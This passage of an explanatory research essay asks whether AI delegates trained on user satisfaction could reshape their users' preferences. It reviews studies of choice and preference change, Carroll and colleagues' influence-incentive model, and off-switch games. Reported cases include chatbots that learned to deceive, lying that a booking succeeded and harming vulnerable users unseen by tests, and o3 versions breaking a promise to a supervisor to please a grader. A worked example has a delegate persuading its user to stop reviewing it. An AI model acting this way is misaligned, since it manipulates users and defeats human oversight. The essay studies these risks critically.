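The results for people who had started on Bing are evidence against the idea that use creates attachment. The researchers paid some of them to use Google for two weeks, and afterwards Google had 16% of their searches, compared with 18% among Bing users who had only had to choose a search engine. If two weeks' use were enough to create an attachment, Google's share should have been higher in the paid group. Allcott and colleagues infer that Bing users had nothing to learn because they already knew what Google was like. But people who already knew Google were probably also used to it, and with only about 30 people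 in each group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Defaults and what people want

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) found a smaller average effect of about 0.43 for a wider range of interventions that included defaults.

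Maier and colleagues (2022) disputed that average in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when the researchers corrected for this, the overall average fell almost to zero. They found the evidence inconclusive for interventions, such as defaults, that change the structure of a choice.

Settling this dispute would reveal little about Ada's tastes, because these studies record what people take and seldom measure what they want. A default could have a huge effect on uptake without changing anyone's preferences. For example, Allcott and colleagues simulate making Bing the default in every browser. Google loses 39 percentage points of market share, but the average user is worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google never switch back. If Chrome users instead have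 to choose a search engine after two weeks, almost all of that loss disappears.

### Whether choosing creates liking

The act of choosing might also change Ada's tastes, apart from any experience of what she chose. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of household goods, choose between two of them, and then rate the whole set again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap "spread", and for fifty years most of them took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

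The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable after giving up something good, and they relieve the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good after all. Another explanation, self-perception theory, is that people don't have perfect access to their own tastes, so they partly infer them from their own behavior.

In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that Brehm's design would produce spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are an imperfect measure of liking. Suppose a person gives items A and B the same first rating, chooses A, and rates both again. Writing A₁ and A₂ for the two ratings of A, and likewise for B,

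spread = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁) = A₂ − B₂, because A₁ = B₁

If liking is stable and the errors in the ratings average out, the expected value of A₂ − B₂ is how much more the person likes A than B. People tend to choose what they like, so among those who choose A this difference will be positive on average. Their choice is evidence of a difference in liking that didn't show up in the first ratings. Chen and Risen prove a more general version that doesn't require the first ratings to be equal.

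They apply the same reasoning to an experiment with four-year-olds. Each child was given three stickers they had seemed to like equally. The child chose one (A) over another (B), and then chose between B and the third (C). Children picked B only 37% of the time, and the original researchers took anything below 50% as a sign that rejecting B had lowered its appeal. But if a child prefers A to B, only three rankings are possible, and C beats B in two of them. A child whose preferences never changed would therefore pick B about a third of the time.

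Chen and Risen then tested the objection. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints, and later ranked them again. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose after it, the prints they would later choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Most of the spread in a standard experiment of this kind might therefore not be caused by choosing.

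Researchers later designed studies that avoid this problem, for instance by controlling for what a choice reveals or by manipulating which option people believe they chose. In an early review, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) pooled the only four such studies they had and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect, so it seems to be real, though modest.

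### When somebody else chooses

Ada no longer chooses her meals, so the effect applies to her only if it also occurs when a computer makes the choice. One set of experiments suggests that it doesn't. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) describes how Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one on instinct. The screen actually showed nothing meaningful, so the choices couldn't reflect any existing preference. People still rated the destination they had "chosen" more highly afterwards, but their ratings didn't change when they believed that a computer had made the choice.

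The same pattern held three years later. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*, people still rated the chosen destinations more highly, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

Nakamura and Kawabata used the same trick with computer-generated faces, in experiments with about 20 people each. People came to like a face more when they thought they had picked it as the one they preferred, but not when the task was to pick the less preferred face or the rounder one. The effect therefore required people to see the choice as an expression of their own liking. In another experiment, the researchers explained before the final ratings that the choices had been meaningless. Ratings of the "chosen" faces still rose, but the experiment had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the explanation weakened the effect.

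On this evidence, Ada would not come to like dal merely because the delegate selected it. She might still come to like it by eating it, as some Google users came to prefer Bing by using it. People in these experiments also had not picked the computer to act for them, whereas Ada chose her delegate and told it what she likes, so she may regard what it orders as partly her own choice.

A person's sense of control may also affect how strongly they favour their own choices. Shang, Tao and Wang (2016), in *Don’t Always Prefer My Chosen Objects*, asked students to imagine that they and a friend had bought six small items for someone else, and told them which three they had "chosen". A reaction-time test then measured how readily the students associated their own items with pleasant words and the friend's items with unpleasant ones, compared with the reverse pairing. Among 87 students, those who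 generally felt freer in their choices showed a stronger bias towards their own items, and felt freedom explained about 11% of the variation in the bias.

Shang and colleagues then tried to change how free people felt. Some students wrote about a time they had made their own decisions, others about a time they had lost control of them, and a control group wrote nothing. The bias averaged 145 milliseconds after essays about freedom, 103 in the control group and 18 after essays about lost control. This fits the idea that people who feel they have little say become less attached to "their" choices.

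But the experiment had only 64 participants, and only the comparison between the two kinds of essay was statistically significant. The difference between the lost-control group and the control group was not (p = 0.075), and the essays about lost control didn't reliably make people feel less free than the control group felt. The students also never chose anything, and the test can't show whether they liked their own items more or the friend's items less. At most, the study gives a tentative reason to expect that people like their own choices less as they lose control. It did not measure any change in the wish for control.

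### Defending a choice one never made

The effect in the holiday experiments depended on people believing they had chosen, and people can be wrong about that. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. When they missed the swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down.

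People also often fail to notice when a food they chose is switched for another. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), supermarket shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then tasted or smelled their choice again after the researchers had secretly switched it for the other one. They noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

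Johansson and colleagues then showed people the same pairs of faces again. Without a swap, people repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they did so 56.6% of the time, and only 43.8% of the time if they hadn't noticed the swap, which means they chose the face they had originally rejected slightly more often than not. At the end, people rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. On average, they rated their original choice 1.2 points higher than the rejected face without a swap, but only 0.2 points higher after one.

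People seem to have had preferences between the faces before any swap. They chose very consistently when nobody interfered, and the researchers had picked pairs that other people rated as differing in attractiveness. Seeing the rejected face for longer doesn't seem to explain why preferences changed. In a further experiment, the researchers openly gave some people the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. These people later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who had experienced a swap. The study can't separate the effect of believing they had made the choice from the effect of having to explain it.

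Whether a substitution is open or hidden matters for how a delegate should work. If Ada's delegate replaces her curry with dal and tells her so, she is more like the people who were openly given the other face. If it shows her a menu it has already filled in and asks her to tap "approve", she may remember the dal as her own choice, and could come to like it more for that reason. If someone then asked why she ordered it, she would probably give a sincere reason, such as liking lentils. Nobody seems to have tested this with a delegate, but if it is true, asking for her approval, which looks like a way to keep her in charge, could also strengthen the delegate's influence on her tastes.

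It would also mislead a delegate that learns from her approvals. *Does choice change preferences* points out that preferences estimated from earlier choices predict later choices only if the patterns behind them are stable. Johansson and colleagues note that someone who picks the less preferred option by chance may come to favour it because they picked it. If Ada approves dal on a tired evening and grows fonder of it as a result, her next approval will seem to confirm that the delegate had judged her tastes correctly.

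## Why optimising for satisfaction can reward changing the person

A delegate trained on its principal's satisfaction can raise its score by making that person easier to satisfy. This incentive was absent when people came to like Bing, or a face they had first rejected, because no system's score depended on the change.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues work out when changing the person earns a higher score than leaving them unchanged. They credit the basic argument to earlier work, including *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper.

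### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a score. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. The reward function stays the same throughout, which is reasonable for chess but less reasonable for a person whose wants may change.

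Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their model is the tuple

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states the outside world can be in, A is the set of actions the AI can take, and Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each state of mind θ has a reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the score a person in that state of mind would assign to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next state of mind. Since this probability depends on a, the AI's action can change the person as well as the world.

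In this model, θ covers anything that affects the person's scores, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes, whereas Kanwal and Tran's model keeps beliefs separate. An incentive to change Ada's θ could therefore be an incentive to mislead her about a restaurant, give her a taste for lentils, or weaken her wish to decide.

Once the reward function can change, "maximise the person's reward" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify which version of the person gives the scores. One option is to let people score each step as they are at that step. This is the real-time objective:

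U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps the objective counts. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to optimising this objective, because the user makes each click with the preferences they have at that moment.

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as the comparison. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that is best by that objective makes the person's states of mind develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

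This definition also counts side effects. If the best way to feed Ada happens to change her tastes, the objective creates an influence incentive. This is true even if the delegate would do just as well without the change, in which case it didn't intend the change by Ward and colleagues' test. The definition is hard to apply to a delegate because it's unclear what doing nothing would mean. Without a delegate, Ada would have to cook, and two years of cooking would change her tastes too.

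### Why it pays to convert Bob

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the real-time objective with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him some or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one as long as the AI keeps showing them. If it stops, he goes back to disliking them.

The original Bob gives −100 to any step in which the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to any step in which it does nothing. The converted Bob gives 100 for conspiracy theories and −100 for nothing. Only the first act of influence costs 100, because the original Bob scores it. The converted Bob scores every later one. Over H steps the totals are

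showing conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(H − 1)

doing nothing: 10H

Over two steps, influencing Bob earns a total of 0 and inaction earns 20. Over three, influence earns 100 and inaction earns 30, and the gap widens with each additional step. Bob's objection counts only once in the total because he no longer objects after the first step.

A defender of the real-time objective could accept this result because, if the scores are right, the converted Bob gains more than the original Bob lost. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes both that we can add up a person's scores over time and that 100 points from one version of Bob mean the same as 100 points from another. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

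Another of the paper's examples depends on comparing scores between versions of a person. Suppose someone gives the AI 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. After being influenced, they give it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing them. Both versions prefer the AI to do nothing, but the real-time objective favours influence at every step except the last, because the changed person gives higher scores for everything. Similarly, Ada's approval might rise because the delegate has made her more generous with her scores.

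We also can't tell from the scores whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same scores for Bob and for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the first nudge, but once she has some energy, she wants the nudges to continue. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, though others would call it paternalistic.

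### When influence pays

Theorem 1 extends the argument beyond invented scores. It applies to a simplified world with finitely many states and actions, where nothing happens by chance. The person starts with one reward function, and the AI can reach a situation where a particular action permanently switches them to a second one. Suppose that after the switch some policy earns a higher long-run average score per step than any policy that never makes the switch. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal under the real-time objective influences the person.

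The proof works because the loss from influencing the person is limited, while the gain keeps growing. Reaching the switch takes a fixed number of steps, so the AI can lose at most a fixed amount, C. If it then gains d more per step than it otherwise could have, the gain outweighs the loss once it has lasted more than C/d steps. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with long-run averages, which no fixed number of early steps can change.

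The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he goes back to his old self when the AI stops. The AI still gets higher scores by influencing him, so it can have an incentive to change someone even when the change is reversible. The incentive depends more on whether some changed version of the person would give higher scores than the unchanged person would give for any service. The theorem assumes that such a version exists, and whether one does for Ada depends on facts about her.

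The obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon, so that training counts fewer steps. If it counts only two, the system can't learn a form of influence that takes ten. Some influence that is still possible also stops being worthwhile, as it does for Bob when only two steps count.

But a system with a short horizon can also miss the downsides of its influence. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a better immediate response than real news, but it leaves the user disillusioned and less responsive to later recommendations. A system that considers only the next step always chooses clickbait for a user who isn't yet disillusioned, whereas one with a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could let the system learn to increase its reward by making people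 addicted.

Influence can become more rewarding than doing nothing as the horizon grows, then become less rewarding again as it grows further. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually going below zero. Its total reward is higher than that of doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested this system at 5 steps and at 20 would miss the incentive to influence the person.

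A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on how long it predicted the user's whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results should, under idealised conditions, converge on the same policy as explicit long-horizon training. By the same reasoning, a delegate that always picked whatever made Ada most likely to renew her subscription could have a horizon of months.

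### Which version of the person gives the scores

Changing the horizon does not settle which scorer to use. The table shows the recommendation for Bob under each of four objectives, assuming he dislikes conspiracy theories at the start.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What it recommends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at that step | Convert him if at least three steps count | His objection counts only once |
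| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone | It would hold him to any view he started with |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Convert him, even if only one step counts | His earlier objections don't count |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, for one step only | Leave him alone | It ignores later costs, as with clickbait |

The initial objective looks safest, since changing Bob can't change the scores his original self would give. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the best policy is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It might encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them. Asking the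 user again from time to time might not help, because someone whose preferences the AI has kept from changing could sincerely say that he wants to keep them.

Optimising for the person's initial preferences doesn't rule out changing the person either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and comes to hate it, but the AI keeps him writing because his original self would have approved.

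The final objective lets an AI do well by changing the person into someone who is satisfied, because it judges outcomes by the preferences the person ends up with. It has some appeal, since people often judge things better in hindsight, but it places no limit on how the AI shapes those later preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. In the end she eats badly, feels no guilt and approves of how it went.

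Carroll and colleagues compare the final objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people choose between responses after reading them. A response that flatters its reader, or sounds more authoritative than it should, can make the reader judge it more favourably, which raises its score. Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives designed to restrain influence, which have problems of their own.

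### Talking Ada out of reviewing

The next example, unlike the earlier ones, involves the wish to decide. Suppose Ada's delegate earns a score each week equal to her approval out of ten (all numbers here are invented). While she wants to review its decisions, she gives it 6, because reviewing takes time and shows her its mistakes. The delegate could spend one week talking her out of reviewing, perhaps by telling her every evening how rarely she changes anything. She finds this irritating and gives it 2 that week. Afterwards she no longer wants to review and gives it 9.

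Over H weeks, the totals are

leaving her alone: 6H

steering her: 2 + 9(H − 1) = 9H − 7

Steering still trails in total satisfaction after two weeks, by 11 to 12, but it leads by 20 to 18 after three weeks and by 461 to 312 after a year. This can happen even if the delegate's decisions have not improved.

The result depends on which Ada scores the weeks. If the original Ada would give only 1 to each week in which she no longer reviewed anything, steering earns a total of 2 + (H − 1), or H + 1, which is less than 6H however long the delegate works for her. But nobody can ask the original Ada once she has changed, so the designer would have to estimate her scores from what she said beforehand. And if she would have tired of reviewing without being persuaded, a delegate that followed her original scores would still keep asking her to review. If instead the changed Ada scores every week, and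 gives the week of persuasion a 9 because she now sees it as a favour, steering scores higher from the first week.

Ada may recover her wish to review, and the delegate would then have to persuade her again. With these numbers, steering still produces a higher total if at least two weeks at 9 follow each week of persuasion, because those three weeks total 20 rather than 18. The theorem's assumption that the change is irreversible therefore matters less than it might seem.

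The incentive is more sensitive to how good the alternative is. If Ada gives a each week while she reviews, p in the week of persuasion and b afterwards, and b is larger than a, steering pays when

H > (b − p)/(b − a)

With the original numbers, the right-hand side is 7/3. If the company made reviewing easy enough that Ada gave the delegate 8 while still reviewing, the right-hand side would be 7, and steering would take eight weeks to produce a higher total score than not steering. If reviewing were no burden and she gave 9 either way, steering would never produce a higher total. If mistakes that Ada would have caught gradually lowered her approval from 9 to 5, steering would produce a lower total in the long run, and a delegate with a long enough horizon would have a reason to keep her reviewing.

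Ada's objection to being changed appears in these sums only as a low score for one week. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express meta-preferences. Ada might care far more about keeping her wish to decide than about one irritating week, but her weekly approval scores would barely reflect that. The sums also assume that a week of persuasion could remove the wish.

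### An off switch that nobody wants to use

Ada's power to review decisions is a small off switch, since it lets her stop an order or a reply before it goes out. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines whether a robot would leave such a switch working. Earlier work it discusses could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The paper proposes that the robot should instead be uncertain about what the human wants, and treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was wrong.

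*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lays out the choices. The robot can take an action worth u to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. The human knows u, but the robot doesn't. A rational human allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth

E[max(u, 0)]

The value of asking is never less than the value of acting, E[u], or of switching off, 0. For example, suppose Ada's delegate thinks an invitation is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to her. Accepting it is worth −1 on average and declining it is worth 0, but asking her is worth 2 on average, because she will accept only if it is worth 4.

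Humans also make mistakes, and a robot that accounts for this has less reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* finds that an uncertain robot has an incentive to leave the switch working if the human is not too irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain.

In these games the human's values are fixed before the robot moves. A delegate that can change Ada's values could also leave the switch working and change whether she wants to use it. If it persuades her to be happy with whatever it chooses, u is positive for every decision it might make. Then E[max(u, 0)] equals E[u], and asking her adds nothing, because the uncertainty that gave the delegate a reason to ask is gone.

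In the example with weekly scores, the delegate never disables anything and the review button works throughout, but after the first week Ada doesn't want to press it. The delegate would pass a safety test that checks only whether the button works. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated interactions for future work, although they would give a delegate the most opportunity to change its principal.

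### What trained systems have done

Researchers have trained systems to test whether they act on such incentives, at first with simulated people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever was likely to be most satisfying given the content they expected. Users with some preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step only, and another to maximise it over a longer horizon. They then scored users' choices against three sets of preferences.

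| Preferences used to score the choices | One-step recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender did better by the real-time measure but much worse by the users' initial preferences. It had shifted users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The one-step recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly.

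This shows that training can produce the strategy the theory predicts. But the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they took the rule for how users' preferences change from an economic model rather than from observation, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real recommenders behave this way.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with chatbots. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and violence in simulated therapy sessions, because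 users who wanted encouragement rewarded it.

Most of these behaviours exploited wants that users already had. The behaviour closest to Ada's case came from a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant largely stopped lying and more often discouraged people from making the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It couldn't make the booking, but it earned better ratings by making users less keen to travel.

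In one version of the therapy sessions, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to behave badly with them and appropriately with everyone else. The 2% had descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions implied that they could make their own decisions. The same thing happened when the descriptions didn't label the 2% as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. If a delegate behaved this way, the principals with the weakest wish to decide might get the worst treatment, while average results looked fine.

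The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a model trained with a simple method can learn to please vulnerable raters at their expense. The users were simulated, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers did not study whether anyone's preferences changed over months. The model also could not have weakened the users' wish to decide for themselves, because the simulated users had no such wish.

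### From the incentive to Ada's delegate

An incentive to change the person may not produce that behaviour, because training may never find the best policy. When Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. This is some evidence that the training methods of 2024 wouldn't produce months-long campaigns of manipulation. It is weaker evidence about better methods, and Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves. With short horizons, their model quickly found harmful strategies, mostly through random variation in what it said, so it is hard to rely on systems failing to find them.

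Ada might also cancel her subscription during the week of persuasion. The delegate would then lose every later score, which should discourage it from steering her. Suppose she leaves at the end of that week with probability q. Over a year, steering then has an expected total of 2 + 459(1 − q), compared with 312 for leaving her alone, so steering still scores higher unless q is above about 32%. If the company averages approval only over its current users, departures might not lower the score at all. The option of leaving also protects Ada least after the change, when she no longer sees a reason to leave.

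Perhaps the most important reply is that companies train many of their assistants on feedback from paid annotators, other AI models and automatic tests, as well as on user approval. Williams and colleagues think annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A delegate trained by annotators who never use it would also gain little from changing Ada in particular, though behaviour that pleased them might happen to change her too.

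However, a delegate that doesn't pursue Ada's approval may pursue somebody else's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether OpenAI's o3 model did what users and developers wanted or what it believed its grader would reward. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work. They tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

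These two aims usually produce the same behaviour, so the researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and company leaders who demand honesty. They trained another on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders demand that tasks be finished at any cost. Each copy then had a coding task it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

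The copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% of the time when they believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with users' preferences. When users and company leaders conflicted, the model's choices changed much less over training.

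Højmark and colleagues also report signs of the same tendency in newer models. In Claude Fable 5, for example, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training score fell.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the model was trying to satisfy its grader, not to change anyone's preferences. They don't show that a delegate would talk Ada out of reviewing. But they make it less reassuring to take her approval out of the score. If a grader rewards finished tasks, each review delays the task and gives Ada a chance to cancel it. A delegate that pursued such a grader's approval would have a reason to discourage her from reviewing, whether or not she ended up more satisfied.

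## Whether the wish to decide for oneself fades

In the example, the delegate talked Ada out of reviewing its decisions in one week, but this was an assumption. Whether any amount of time would be enough depends on how much people want to decide when deciding brings them nothing else, and on whether living with a delegate changes that. Economists and psychologists have measured the wish to decide quite carefully, but they have much less evidence about whether it changes.

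### Paying to stay in charge

Someone may refuse to hand over a decision only because they expect to do better alone. Ada might do this if she is sick of lentils this week and her delegate doesn't know. An experimenter therefore has to separate the wish to decide from the expectation of a better result.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did this with a two-player game between a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to make a decision that affects both players' pay. Whoever holds the right picks one of two projects and then chooses how much costly effort to put in, which sets the project's chance of success. The players' interests conflict over the choice of project. The principal can set a minimum level of effort, and the right passes to the agent only if the agent is willing to put in at least that much.

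A principal who sets a high minimum gives up the right only in return for a good chance of success. At the minimum itself, keeping the right and giving it up should be equally attractive to her. Each of these options amounts to a lottery, with some chance of a good payment and some chance of a worse one. Later, the researchers showed her both lotteries without mentioning the game, and measured how much certain money each was worth to her. Since the two options were equally attractive in the game,

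value of the lottery if she keeps control + value of control itself = value of the lottery if she delegates

On average, principals valued the lotteries they would get by delegating 16.7% more than those they would get by keeping control, so they had demanded something extra for giving up the right to decide. This happened in all ten versions of the game, and people who valued control highly in one version tended to do so in the others, which suggests a fairly stable preference. Principals valued control more when more money was at stake. They also valued it more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, so a delegate with the same preferences as Ada may not reduce her wish to decide for herself.

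But holding the right to decide in this game also meant deciding for someone else. Some principals may have enjoyed having power over the agent, or disliked depending on the agent's effort, and neither motive is the same as wanting to decide for oneself.

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), fifty people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes, each deciding only for themselves. In one block of trials, choosing the right shape won £10, and in another it avoided a loss of £10. The researchers told people to look for a rule, if there was one, but the outcomes were random and everyone was right half the time. After 120 practice trials, people could hand each choice to an algorithm, whose success rate and fee were shown on the screen.

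Someone who wanted only to maximise their earnings would have delegated on half of the trials, but people delegated on about 29%. They kept the choice for themselves nearly half the time when the algorithm was likely to earn them more, and delegated only about 5% of the time when they would do better alone.

Overconfidence explains part of this, since people estimated that they picked the right shape 57% of the time. But even after allowing for each person's estimate, people were as likely to delegate as not only when the algorithm offered about £2.50 more than they expected to earn themselves, on a choice worth only about £5. They estimated quite accurately how often they had made the right decision about delegating, so they seem to have known that keeping control was costing them money.

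One weakness is that people saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate, but rated their accuracy only once, at the end. Someone with a strong hunch about a particular pair might have kept that choice because they expected to win it.

People delegated slightly less as the trials went on, and in the block with losses this trend was statistically significant. However, the researchers didn't show them the outcomes of these trials, so unlike Ada with her delegate, they had no chance to be won over by good results.

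### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, gave each person a choice between two options that the person liked equally. Choosing therefore brought no better result, so they did not have to estimate what people expected to gain by it.

The researchers first had to find two lotteries that each participant valued equally. Lottery A gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600 points. Lottery B gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, X. Lottery A is worth 1,350 points on average, so someone who cared only about averages would find the two equally good when X was 2,100. Someone who disliked risk would need a larger X. Each participant made ten choices between A and versions of B, while a program adjusted X to find the value that made that person indifferent. The program also checked whether each person's answers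 were consistent.

The participant then faced the two matched lotteries. They could pay p points to choose between the lotteries themselves, or let an anonymous participant choose for free. The anonymous participant received the same pay whichever lottery they chose. The price changed over ten rounds and was negative in some, which meant people received a bonus for making the choice themselves.

Let U be the value of either lottery to a person, and d the value they place on making the choice. Their two options are then worth

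choosing: U + d − p

delegating: U

Because U is the same in both cases, the person should choose for themselves whenever p is less than d. The highest price they will pay therefore measures how much they value choosing. If they care only about results, d is zero and they won't pay anything. If d is negative, they would rather not choose and will give up a bonus to avoid it.

The main online experiment included 1,422 people. The researchers repeated it for much higher stakes with students in a Swiss laboratory. In a later online experiment, people could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person.

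| Who or what would choose instead | People | Paid to choose | Price of zero | Paid not to choose | Average price, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person (online) | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 |
| Another person (laboratory) | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 |
| A coin toss (online) | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 |

In the main experiment, people would give up an average of 5% of the lottery's value, or less than seven pence, to choose for themselves. But this average combines people with opposite preferences. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14% on average to do so, and those who didn't would give up 9% to avoid it.

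The method works only if people were indifferent between the lotteries. Those who kept the choice picked A 49.3% of the time and B 50.7%, as one would expect if they were indifferent. For the half or so of participants who gave highly consistent answers in the first stage, the researchers estimate that any remaining difference between the lotteries was worth less than 1% of the lotteries' value, while the average price was 76 points. However, the researchers excluded another 370 people whose point of indifference they could not identify.

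About 46% of people in the main experiment put no positive value on choosing, even though nobody had given them a delegate. If the same were true of meals, many people would be content to let a delegate choose their food without having lost any wish to choose it.

The prices are also small enough that the benefit of a good delegate's choices could easily exceed them. Suppose choosing her own dinner is worth 50p to Ada, and the delegate reliably finds dinners worth £1 more to her than the ones she would have picked. She will let it choose, even though she wants to decide as much as she did before. If the delegate's choices then got worse, she would go back to choosing for herself.

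A questionnaire might also be a poor way to find out whether Ada still wants to decide. Freundt and colleagues compared the prices people paid with their answers to five standard questionnaire measures, including one of how much people like to be in control, and found that none was closely related to the price. If a delegate's maker regularly asked Ada whether she felt in control, her answers could be reassuring while her wish to choose was disappearing, or worrying while it was intact.

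Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that lotteries are an unusual thing to choose between. Few people express who they are by picking one. Ada might pay a great deal to decide whether she stays in the choir but nothing to choose between two gambles.

### A person, a coin or a machine

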